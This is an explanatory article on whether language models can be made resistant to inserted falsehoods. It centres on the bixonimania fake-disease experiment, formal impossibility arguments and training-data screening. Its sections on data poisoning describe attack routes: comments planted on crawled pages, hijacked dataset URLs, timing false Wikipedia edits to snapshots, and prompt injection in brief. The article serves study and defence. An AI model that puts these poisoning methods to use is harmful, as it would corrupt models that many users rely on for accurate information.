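# Can a language model be made fully resistant to inserted false information?

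## How false information gets into a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are language models with a chat window. Because a model takes its material from text that people write, people can feed it falsehoods. *Inserted false information* is a false statement that someone places where a model will learn from it or read it, whether on purpose or by publishing an honest mistake. Developers, buyers and regulators want to know how well a given model resists such statements, and whether anyone could guarantee that it does. In a well-documented case from 2024, a Swedish research team made up an eye disease.

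### The bixonimania case

In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began to publish material about "bixonimania", a condition they had invented. Sufferers supposedly got sore eyes and pink eyelids from the blue light of screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review. In an interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she wanted to show her students, most of them in health fields, how text travels from the web into a chatbot's answers.

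The team made the forgery easy to spot. Google Translate renders the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser", and his university does not exist. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), dated 26 April, reports a detector with 92% accuracy but also states that "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* (2024), dated 6 May, describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. It names the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder, "for its work in advanced trickery". Both papers put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red. The condition's name was also a clue. Osmanovic Thunström chose it because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye condition would carry, La Nación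 (2026) reported.

Chatbots were repeating claims about the disease within weeks. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot produced the sentence "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini gave blue light as the cause, and OpenAI's ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms matched. Perplexity, a search engine that uses a language model, gave the prevalence as one person in 90,000, the same figure as in the April paper's abstract. Some of these answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, and others followed questions about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the answers first covered conjunctivitis and allergies, and bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

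Bixonimania then appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) describes 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). One sentence in the paper presents bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure".

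The article remained published for sixteen months, until the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker asked the journal about it while preparing a report for Nature. Cureus retracted it on 30 March 2026 over three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The retraction notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), in *Retraction*, records that the authors disagreed. Nature published its report on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the May paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

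The chatbots' answers improved unevenly. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, ChatGPT's answer to Nature in March 2026 was that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label, but a few days later it answered that the disease was real. La Nación found more cautious wording from Copilot (not yet a widely recognised diagnosis) and Perplexity (an "emerging term"), though both phrases still suggest the disease could be real. Retellings of the hoax also introduced errors. A viral thread in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania; aicentral's *Bixonimania* traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. So many pages now expose the hoax that asking a chatbot about bixonimania tests little except whether those pages have reached it.

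### Training or live search?

Nobody has shown publicly how the made-up disease got into the chatbots' answers. Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. This is plausible because the Mozilla Foundation (2024) counts Common Crawl among the most important sources of training data for generative AI. The OECD incident database entry *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* also attributes this to training data, but an AI wrote the text, which offers no evidence.

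Live web search is a more likely source of the April 2024 answers than training data, at least for Copilot and Perplexity, which search as they answer. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots take in real-time information. Common Crawl finished one crawl on 5 March, according to its *February/March 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024), before the first Medium post went up on 16 March. The next crawl ran from 12 to 25 April and ended the day before the first preprint appeared. *April 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024) is dated 1 May, so no model could have learned about bixonimania from those files in time to answer questions in April. AI companies also run their own crawlers, so the dates do not rule out training altogether, but preparing a large model usually takes months. Answers from 2025 and 2026 could have come from either route, or both.

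The uncertainty matters because taking the preprint down largely solves the problem for a chatbot that found it by searching, but has no effect on a model that learned from it in training.

### How a model learns and what it reads

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside it are billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Given a run of tokens, the model uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. In *pretraining*, the first and largest round of training, a computer runs through an enormous body of general text and scores the model at each position with a quantity known as the loss:

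loss = −ln p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the training text contains the words "Bixonimania comes from blue light", and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.01 after "Bixonimania comes from". The loss on that word is 4.6. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make "blue" more probable there. If repeated adjustments raise the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

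The formula has no term for truth. The nudge is the same whether or not the disease exists, and the sentence "this entire paper is made up" is, to the training program, one more stretch of text to predict. Truth comes in indirectly. Accurate statements tend to recur in many independent texts and to fit with one another, so a model that predicts text well will complete a great many sentences correctly. A rare topic lacks that protection, because a handful of pages may be all the text there is. (How many documents it takes to shift a model's answers is something researchers have measured.)

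A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers change that by *fine-tuning*, a later and smaller round or rounds of training. They train the model on example conversations, then have people or other models score its answers, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Fine-tuning produces the helpful tone, the refusals and the advice to see a doctor. It can also correct particular errors or introduce new ones, since a scorer who does not know the facts will reward whatever looks right. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against treating the pretrained model and the finished product as the same thing. A falsehood in the pretraining text may or may not appear in the finished product's answers.

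A model's weights normally stay fixed when it answers a question, but its *context* varies. The context is all the text the model processes when it answers: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents, saved notes and the results of any tools. Many chatbots also use *retrieval*, fetching pages or documents and adding them to the context before the model answers. Western University's *Using Web Search and Memory Functions to Make Your Chatbot Experience Safer* describes how the chatbot turns the question into a search query, runs the search, opens the documents it finds and turns them into an answer. To produce the answer, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

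A language model receives all its input, including the developer's instructions and any web pages, as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part came from, and fine-tuning teaches the model to treat the parts differently, but this learned tendency can fail. *Prompt injection* exploits that failure by getting the model to treat text supplied as data as if it were an instruction.

### The routes in

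Lin distinguishes between information in a model's weights, in its context and in external stores it can access. Someone can insert a falsehood into any of the three.

| Route | What a person does | Whom it can affect | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishes false text that a crawler copies, or adds it to fine-tuning examples or scores | Every user of the trained model | Training again without the text, or further training against it |
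| Weights | Edits the numbers in a copy of the model and passes the copy on | Users of that copy | Going back to a clean copy |
| Prompt | States the falsehood in a question or an attached file | Whoever is in that conversation | Starting a new conversation |
| Stored memory | Causes the software to save a false note for later conversations | Everyone who shares that memory, often a single user | Deleting the note |
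| Retrieved pages | Puts a false page where a search will find it | Anyone whose question brings the page up | Taking the page down, or excluding it from the search |

*Data poisoning* means placing material in training data to change the trained model's output or behavior. It requires only a web page that a crawler will visit, not access to the developer's systems. Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly, but this requires the weights file, so the risk is mainly to models that anyone may download, alter and republish.

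False information most often enters through the prompt, because users are often wrong. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests models with simulated patients who insist on their own diagnosis. One is an exhausted patient who has settled on a rare disease after months of research. The script forbids adding any symptom, test result or history beyond the case, so the patient can insist but has no new evidence to offer. The wording of a false claim also matters. A 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, summarised in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios approved by clinicians. It found that existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones when both were written in familiar clinical language. Apart from their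 jokes, the bixonimania papers were written in that language too.

Retrieval gives an outsider the quickest way to reach many people, as a BBC journalist found with a page about eating hot dogs.

False information can also pass from one route to another. A page that a chatbot finds by search this month may be in a training set next year. An author may copy a chatbot's answer into an article, which other chatbots then retrieve. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the Cureus citation made the models more likely to treat bixonimania as real, because a peer-reviewed journal had now named it. Corrections spread less reliably. Labenbacher and colleagues (2026) advise people who use AI literature tools to check sources independently until the tools systematically check for retractions.

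### True, faithful, consistent

People who call a model reliable may mean any of three things. An answer is *true* if it matches the world and *faithful* if it matches a given source. A model is *consistent* if it gives the same answer however and whenever someone asks. The bixonimania case shows that a model can have one of these properties while lacking another.

Take Perplexity's one in 90,000. The figure is faithful to the abstract of the April preprint, and it is false. Nor need it be consistent: a chatbot that gives the figure only while the preprint is among its search results will answer differently once the preprint is gone. (Faithfulness also depends on how much of the source one counts. A faithful summary of the whole paper would have mentioned that the paper was made up.)

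In March 2026, ChatGPT correctly answered that the disease was probably made up. That answer did not match the preprint's abstract, and ChatGPT stopped giving it within a week.

A model that always said a virus causes bixonimania, however and whenever it was asked, would pass any test that only compared its answers with each other, even though no such virus exists and neither preprint mentions one. Stable answers may reflect little more than familiarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes statements from existing fiction, which were probably in the model's training data, from synthetic statements that were not, and links stability to familiarity. "Belief" here means that a model consistently answers and reasons as if a statement were true, with no claim about its inner life.

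### Hallucinations are a different problem

Models also produce falsehoods that nobody inserted. These are called *hallucinations*, and a standard example is a reference to a book that does not exist. Western University explains that a model on its own generates text similar to its training data and does not look up entries in a catalogue. It can therefore combine a likely title, author and year into a reference to a book that was never written. *Generative AI and health misinformation* likewise attributes false health advice to the design of these models, which favours plausible text over correct text. References are convenient for studying hallucinations on a large scale, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) does, because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

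It can be hard to tell from a single answer whether a false claim is a hallucination or was inserted. One clue is whether different models give the same detail. Chatbots from different companies linked an unheard-of disease to blue light, which they are unlikely to have invented independently. Hallucinated details more often change from one attempt to the next, although some recur. A better test is to remove the suspect document and ask again. This takes minutes if the document is a retrieved page, but if it was in the training data, the model has to be retrained without it, which few people can afford.

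Some errors combine inserted false information with hallucination. If a user asks how to treat a disease that does not exist and the model recommends a cream, the user has supplied the false disease and the model has made up the treatment. A hallucinated reference can also become inserted false information if an author publishes it in an article and a later model trains on that article.

Hallucination and inserted falsehoods also need different remedies. A model could still invent references even if its developer removed every false statement from the training data. A low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a model resists inserted falsehoods, because a model that never invented anything could still repeat a forged paper from its context.

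## What a full guarantee would have to promise

A full guarantee would have to cover forged papers and false pages that nobody has tried on the model yet, including any written by someone who has read the guarantee. A developer can report only how the model did against the ones people have already tried.

### The guarantee in symbols

Let w be a way the world might be, and T(w) the text that this world would supply to a model if nobody interfered: training data, prompt, retrieved pages, everything. A is the set of changes that an adversary may make to that text. M is the model, training included, and M(q, t) is its answer to question q when the text is t. A *truthfulness guarantee* is a proof of the following:

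For every world w, every question q and every change a in A, the answer M(q, a(T(w))) is true in w.

Weakening any "every" leaves a more familiar kind of claim, such as an accuracy score if the guarantee holds only for most questions, or a test result if it holds only for the changes we tried. The order also matters, because the developer must fix M before the adversary, who has access to M, chooses *a*. The developer's job would be much easier if they could retrain after each attack.

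A model's answers are partly random, so a realistic version would replace "is true" with "is true with probability at least 1 − ε", for some small ε. The guarantee also needs a second clause listing the questions the model must answer, because a model that never answers satisfies the condition as it stands.

Researchers can sometimes obtain a *certificate*, a proof that an answer stays the same under any change within a stated limit: M(q, a(t)) = M(q, t) for every a in A. The formula does not include the world w, so the proof can hold even when the answer is wrong.

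The set A comes from the *threat model*, a statement of what an adversary can change, how much of it, and what the adversary knows. Whether anyone can meet the guarantee depends largely on A. If the adversary can change nothing, the guarantee reduces to ordinary accuracy, which is already hard to achieve. If the adversary can rewrite everything the model reads about a topic, no model can meet the guarantee for that topic. Most real cases lie somewhere between, and it is easy to misjudge where. The team behind bixonimania added two blog posts and two preprints to the web. These made up almost none of all training text, but at the time they were nearly all the text about bixonimania. Under a threat model that only caps the adversary at a tiny percentage of all the data, the team would count as very weak despite that control. To be useful, a cap has to limit the adversary's share of the text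 about each question.

### Two worlds with the same text

Suppose two preprints describe a new eye condition, X, this time without any jokes. In world A, doctors examined the patients and wrote up what they found. In world B, somebody made the patients up and wrote identical preprints. In both worlds, a user asks a language model whether X exists.

1. "X exists" is true in world A and false in world B.
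2. The threat model allows the adversary in world B to produce exactly the text that world A would supply honestly.
3. The model's answer depends only on the question, the text and chance, and these are alike in both worlds. It therefore answers "yes" with the same probability p in both, and "no" with the same probability r.
4. In world A the model is wrong with probability r. In world B it is wrong with probability p.
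5. If the model always answers yes or no, p + r = 1. At least one of the two error rates is then one half or more, and if the worlds are equally likely the expected error is exactly one half. (A model that sometimes gives a third, irrelevant answer does worse.)
6. If the model abstains with probability c, the expected error falls to (1 − c)/2. It reaches zero only when the model always abstains.

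The guarantee has to hold in both worlds, so no model that answers this question can satisfy it. The argument does not depend on the model's size, design or training. A human expert who had only the same two preprints would face the same problem.

The argument depends on step 2, which often fails in practice. Forgers make mistakes, such as giving blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, and a careful reader can use these to detect the forgery. A standard formula gives the lowest possible error rate as ½(1 − TV) when the two worlds are equally likely. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of possible texts. If the worlds are identical, TV is 0 and the error rate is 50%. A TV of 0.8 lowers the error rate to 10%, and it can reach zero only if the two worlds never produce the same text. *On the Inseparability of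 Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) applies the formula to the related problem of telling a developer's instructions from untrusted text.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a version for language models in which abstaining does not help either. Their example is a question about what "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study" concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if there is no such researcher, the model should abstain. They require the right behaviour with probability at least 1 − ε in each case. A model that receives only the question behaves the same way in both cases, so its probabilities of answering and of abstaining would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε). For any ε below one half, this sum exceeds 1, which is impossible.

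That theorem doesn't apply to a model with retrieval, since the fetched documents may differ between the worlds. Mason and Anand reply with a second theorem, about learning. Suppose a supervisor rewards the model's answers but can put only a fixed amount of effort into checking each one, and checking a plausible fabrication takes more than that. The supervisor then observes the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, so the model gets no signal from which to learn the difference. This holds only as long as checking takes too much effort. They restrict the theorem to supervision of a deployed model, because people who prepare training data can take as long as they like over each example.

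Their own remedy is to measure the model's entropy, roughly how spread out its probabilities are over possible next tokens, and use it to separate grounded answers from fabricated ones. This method scores 0.757 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It helps against hallucination but not with the two preprints, because a model with the same weights and context computes the same entropy whether or not the patients existed. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes the more general point that truth lies outside the model, so in the worst case no internal signal can certify it.

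### Older forms of the argument

Computer scientists met the same difficulty more than forty years ago, in machines whose parts can fail. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, overturned the general assumption that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the result as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who compare notes, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Perhaps Lieutenant 2 is lying. Perhaps the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 has the same messages in either case, and since he must obey a loyal commander, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning a loyal Lieutenant 2 has to retreat when his order is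 to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal officers do opposite things. (The paper warns readers to be "very suspicious" of informal reasoning like this, and points to the earlier paper for a rigorous proof.)

Information theory has a counterpart for an adversary who interferes with a communication line. A line is *symmetrizable* if the interference can imitate a genuine message well enough that the receiver cannot tell which message the sender chose. *The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited* proves that, when the sender and receiver use a fixed code, the rate of reliable communication is zero if and only if the line is symmetrizable. The "only if" is encouraging because it means some information can get through reliably whenever the interference cannot imitate genuine messages that well.

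The version closest to training data comes from robust statistics. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a dataset in which half the points are real and half are fake. The fake half may have exactly the same shape as the real half, shifted some distance away, so nothing in the data shows which half has the true average. The paper therefore counts an algorithm as successful if it returns a short list of answers and at least one is accurate. In this example, a list of two would be enough.

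### What a report is worth

Real questions seldom come at even odds. Take a claim that has a probability of 0.2 before anyone reports on it. A report in its favour appears 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the probability once the report has appeared:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Now let an adversary plant such reports when the claim is false. The chance of a report for a true claim stays at 90%.

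| Chance of a report if the claim is false | Probability of the claim, given a report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.20 |

In the bottom row, the report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the probability stays at its starting value of 0.2. A doctor who publishes a genuine finding therefore has no more effect on a reasonable reader than a liar does. The absence of a report also becomes uninformative. Without the adversary, it would have lowered the probability to about 0.03, but now it leaves the probability at 0.2.

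This assumes that the reader knows what the adversary can do. A reader who still believes the 10% figure will move to 0.69 after reading a forgery. A language model has no explicit figure to look up, only a tendency learned in training, which may reflect a time when forgeries were rarer.

An adversary does the most damage with a source whose reports are unrelated to the truth. A source that consistently lies is still informative to a reader who knows this. For example, if a source supports true claims 10% of the time and false ones 90% of the time, its support for a claim lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.2 to about 0.03.

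Philosophers have argued over the same effect in fake video. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) holds that convincing fakes reduce how much information all videos, including real ones, carry to viewers. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that deepfakes are much less worrying given the social norms that govern recordings, and that faked photographs provide a long precedent. In terms of the table, this reply means that norms can keep the chance of a false report low even when anyone could make one. That seems right about average risk, but a guarantee has to cover everything an adversary may do, however few people do it.

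### Accepting corrections, resisting lies

A model that never moved from 0.2 would be immune to false reports but useless for reading news, medical research or retraction notices. Once the Cureus article on periorbital melanosis had presented bixonimania as real, chatbots needed to take a short notice from the journal seriously. A rule to ignore any single document that contradicts a peer-reviewed article would have left the error in place.

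The same distance that set the lowest error also limits how well a model can do both jobs. Let t be the rate at which a model accepts true corrections and f the rate at which it accepts false ones. For any rule whatever,

t − f ≤ TV

where TV now compares the text of true corrections with the text of false ones. If TV is 0.8, a model that accepts 95% of true corrections must accept at least 15% of lies. If forgers can imitate true corrections perfectly, TV is 0 and the two rates are equal: each point of added resistance to lies costs a point of openness to corrections. Training can move a model along this line. To get past it, somebody has to give the model something that makes true and false corrections look different.

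People face the same choice with each other. The essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that if false arguments in some field sound just as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence, and people should keep their earlier opinion. The author is glad that the policy covers only some subjects, since someone who applied it everywhere would stop learning from argument.

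Philosophers of testimony fall into two camps that roughly match the two ends of the trade-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt. Reductionists object that this allows gullibility, such as believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Non-reductionists reply that the stricter rule would stop small children from learning from their parents and travellers from taking a stranger's directions. A chatbot with web search is in much the same position as the traveller, but some of the pages it finds were written specifically to mislead chatbots.

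### Four exits

The two-worlds argument has premises, and a developer who can make one of them false is free of its conclusion for the questions concerned.

One trusted document that the adversary cannot tamper with may be enough to show whether a source is honest or lying. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tests this with matched pairs of scenarios. In each pair, a source reports results round by round, honestly in one scenario and dishonestly in the other. The prompt includes a verified record of one round's real result, and a model can tell the two scenarios apart only by comparing that record with the source's report. A model that always answers with the same letter scores exactly 50%. One record is enough here because a lying source in this test lies in every round. A source that lied in other rounds but told the truth in the recorded one would go undetected.

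Charikar and colleagues expect that picking the right answer from a list of m candidates takes a number of verified data points that grows only as log(m), so doubling the list adds a roughly fixed number of checks. The quality of the result depends on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so choosing among them with trusted data still left a large error. These results also concern quantities such as averages, where each verified point bears on the answer. Facts about rare diseases are different, because twenty verified statements about conjunctivitis don't help settle whether X exists.

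*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that there also isn't enough trusted text to train a model on nothing else. It estimates that a billion people writing a page a day would produce about a hundred times as many words in a decade as all books contain, and only some of those books are trustworthy.

Someone also has to decide which source to trust, and cannot do so by consulting more of the same text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with people's testimony. Checking Alice's word may require Bill's, checking Bill's may require Carly's, and the chain either runs on forever or returns to Alice. A developer therefore has to state the trusted source as an assumption. Digital signatures then let a recipient check that a message came from that source. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures,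 loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are, because a commander who sends two different orders has signed both. But a signature only proves who wrote a message, so it can't rule out false information in a genuine article from a genuine journal, such as the Cureus article.

A full guarantee would have to limit how many sources an adversary can corrupt. In the Byzantine generals problem, generals who exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement if and only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Four generals can therefore cope with one traitor. When the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has two correct copies of the order against at most one false one, and takes the majority. The same idea works for a model that consults ten sources, if at least six are correct on the question at hand and the model goes with the majority. It is hard to establish that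 six are correct, because sources copy from one another, and a forger who fools one may in effect have fooled three. Even the generals' algorithm guarantees only agreement. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty input device supplies meaningless values, the most their method can do is make every processor use the same meaningless value.

A model that declines to answer questions about X avoids being wrong in either world. But in world A, where a patient may have the disease, declining withholds information the patient may need. An adversary can also plant a well-made contradiction on a subject to make a cautious model stop answering questions about it.

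A less drastic option is to report what the sources contain, without judging whether it is true. "Two preprints describe a condition called X" is true whether or not X exists. Karpowicz proves that software can check whether the approved evidence supports an answer without knowing the truth, provided that the answer makes finitely many claims and a procedure exists for deciding whether the evidence supports each one. But he also proves that support and truth are independent, so a fully supported answer can still be false. If an approved document gives the boiling point of water as 100°C at every altitude, an answer that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest is fully supported but about 30°C too high.

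**Questions with checkable answers.** 17 × 23 equals 391 in every possible world. The first step of the argument therefore fails for such questions, and a calculator will expose a false answer however many web pages an adversary writes to support it. Mathematical proofs and some properties of computer programs can also be checked, within the limits of the checker. Whether it is raining in Oslo is checkable in a looser sense, because the model, or someone on its behalf, can consult a rain gauge. The gauge then becomes a trusted source, with the same risks as any other.

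### Four kinds of limit

People who write that a problem of this sort is "impossible" mean at least four different things.

| Kind of limit | What researchers have proved | Main assumption | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Two worlds with identical text force an error or an abstention | The adversary can imitate honest text exactly | A trusted source, a cap, or a check on the answer |
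| Statistics | Lower bounds on error for particular tasks when part of the data is false | A stated share of bad data and a stated type of data | More or better data, or a weaker adversary |
| Computing cost | Some learning tasks are very hard with even a little bad data | Worst-case data; usually also that P is not equal to NP | Easier data, or approximate answers |
| Model design | Certain designs cannot perfectly keep untrusted text from affecting control decisions | Instructions and data share one internal pathway | A different design |

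Missing information and the statistical lower bounds limit every possible reader of the same data, human or machine. The computational limits would not apply to a reader with unlimited computing time, and the design limits apply only to models built in a certain way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of ability. It defines an honest answer as one that reports whatever the system finds most probable. An honest answer is also true if the system's observations make the correct answer the most probable one and its model of the world is accurate enough to use those observations properly. Better training can make that model more accurate, but it cannot supply observations that the adversary has removed or faked. In the two-worlds case, the observations favor the wrong answer in at least one world, or favor no answer at all.

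The statistical theorems are sound, but whether they apply to language models is disputed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training a secure large model is very unlikely to be easier than estimating an average securely, a task with known lower bounds, and they conclude that security will always greatly reduce accuracy. Their argument extends the bounds from averages to language models by analogy. The analogy is plausible, but a developer could accept every bound and still doubt it.

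Charikar and colleagues cite proofs that even learning to separate two groups of points with a straight boundary is NP-hard once any fixed share of the data is bad. This means no fast method works in all cases unless P equals NP, which would surprise most computer scientists. Such results apply to the worst dataset anyone could construct. Some impossibility results for language models rest instead on computability, meaning what a computer could do with unlimited time. Karpowicz describes one such proof, that language models cannot learn every computable function and so must sometimes be wrong. The proof is correct, but it is little help in estimating how often a model will be wrong about medicine.

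Limits that come from a system's design are the easiest to avoid, at least in theory. The inseparability theorem of Pant and colleagues does not apply to a system that processes instructions and outside text separately, or that leaves decisions about tools to a program outside the model. The theorem is also about whether outside text can control a model, not whether that text is true. A model that never mistook a sentence in a preprint for an instruction still could not tell from the preprint whether the patients existed.

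## Screening the training data

Any guarantee of resistance requires a limit on how much of the text about a question an adversary can write. Developers try to enforce this limit by screening documents before training. They choose sources, record where each document came from, remove duplicates and score the remaining pages for quality. They can also check claims against a reference, but this takes far more work.

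### Choosing sources

Training sets usually hold between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Most draw on Common Crawl, which has over 300 billion web pages and adds three to five billion a month. At that scale, developers choose websites rather than pages. The filtering for FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens, begins with a blocklist of web addresses, but that list is meant to remove adult content, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

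The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes propaganda in bulk, is an obvious candidate for a blocklist. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single blocklist entry would remove nearly all of them.

Pages in Common Crawl do not always reach a model. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The model could not do the same with pages from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them. The test could not cover most Pravda articles because they appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data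 ends. A model that can complete an article from memory also will not necessarily tell users that its claims are true.

A blocklist doesn't help when the false statement is on a respectable site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied false text in public comment sections. To avoid putting false comments online, they worked with archived copies of pages, which they ran through a published screening process. They estimate that comments planted on about 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages could reach the final training set. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one large modern training set. They suggest removing comments or treating them more strictly than the main text of a page.

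Reliable text that could offset false pages is also getting harder to use. Websites can ask crawlers not to collect their pages, and a developer who honours these requests loses the BBC, The New York Times, WebMD and the JAMA Network of medical journals, among others listed in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that over a fifth of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value, came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025.

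### Recording where text came from

FineWeb-Edu keeps the exact web address and collection date of each piece of text. Developers can use these records to find and delete a page once somebody exposes it as false, but not to tell whether a page is true. After the Cureus retraction, for instance, a developer with good records could have removed the article from the next training set.

Records can also reveal that a page has changed since someone selected it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that attackers could exploit such changes. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses, so each user had to download the pictures again, and whoever controlled an address by then could supply different content. Wikipedia had a related weakness, because its regular copies preserve any false edit that is live when the copy is made,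 even if an editor removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the image lists.

The researchers told the maintainers of ten affected datasets, and six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be included. They estimated that waiting a day would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

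Strict hash checking would throw out many harmless files, because resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A matching hash also shows only that a file is unchanged, so the check would not have caught the bixonimania preprints, which were forged from the start.

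### Removing duplicates

Copies matter because a model trains on each one, so a statement that appears a hundred times gets a hundred nudges. Most developers remove near-copies with a method called MinHash. It breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words and estimates how many runs two pages share:

similarity = runs found in both pages / distinct runs found in either page

When a network of websites republishes one article under different headlines, the copies will have a similarity close to 1, and the filter will keep only one. Repeated comments are much harder to catch. If two unrelated 800-word pages carry the same planted 38-word comment, each page has 796 five-word runs, and the pages share the 34 that lie inside the comment. Their similarity is 34/1,558, or about 2%, and no sensible filter would treat them as copies. Graf and colleagues included a duplicate filter that compared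 whole documents, and it did not change how many planted comments survived.

Rewording also makes the method fail, and language models can reword text easily. FineWeb's makers also compare pages only within each crawl, so an article that appears in several crawls can remain in the dataset several times.

Some developers go further and have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, because a faithful rewrite keeps a page's claims whether or not they are true.

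### Scoring quality

To build FineWeb-Edu, developers had a Llama model grade web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then used 450,000 of these grades to train a smaller program to score the remaining pages. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 removes about 92% of the text, according to *EngGPT2* (2026).

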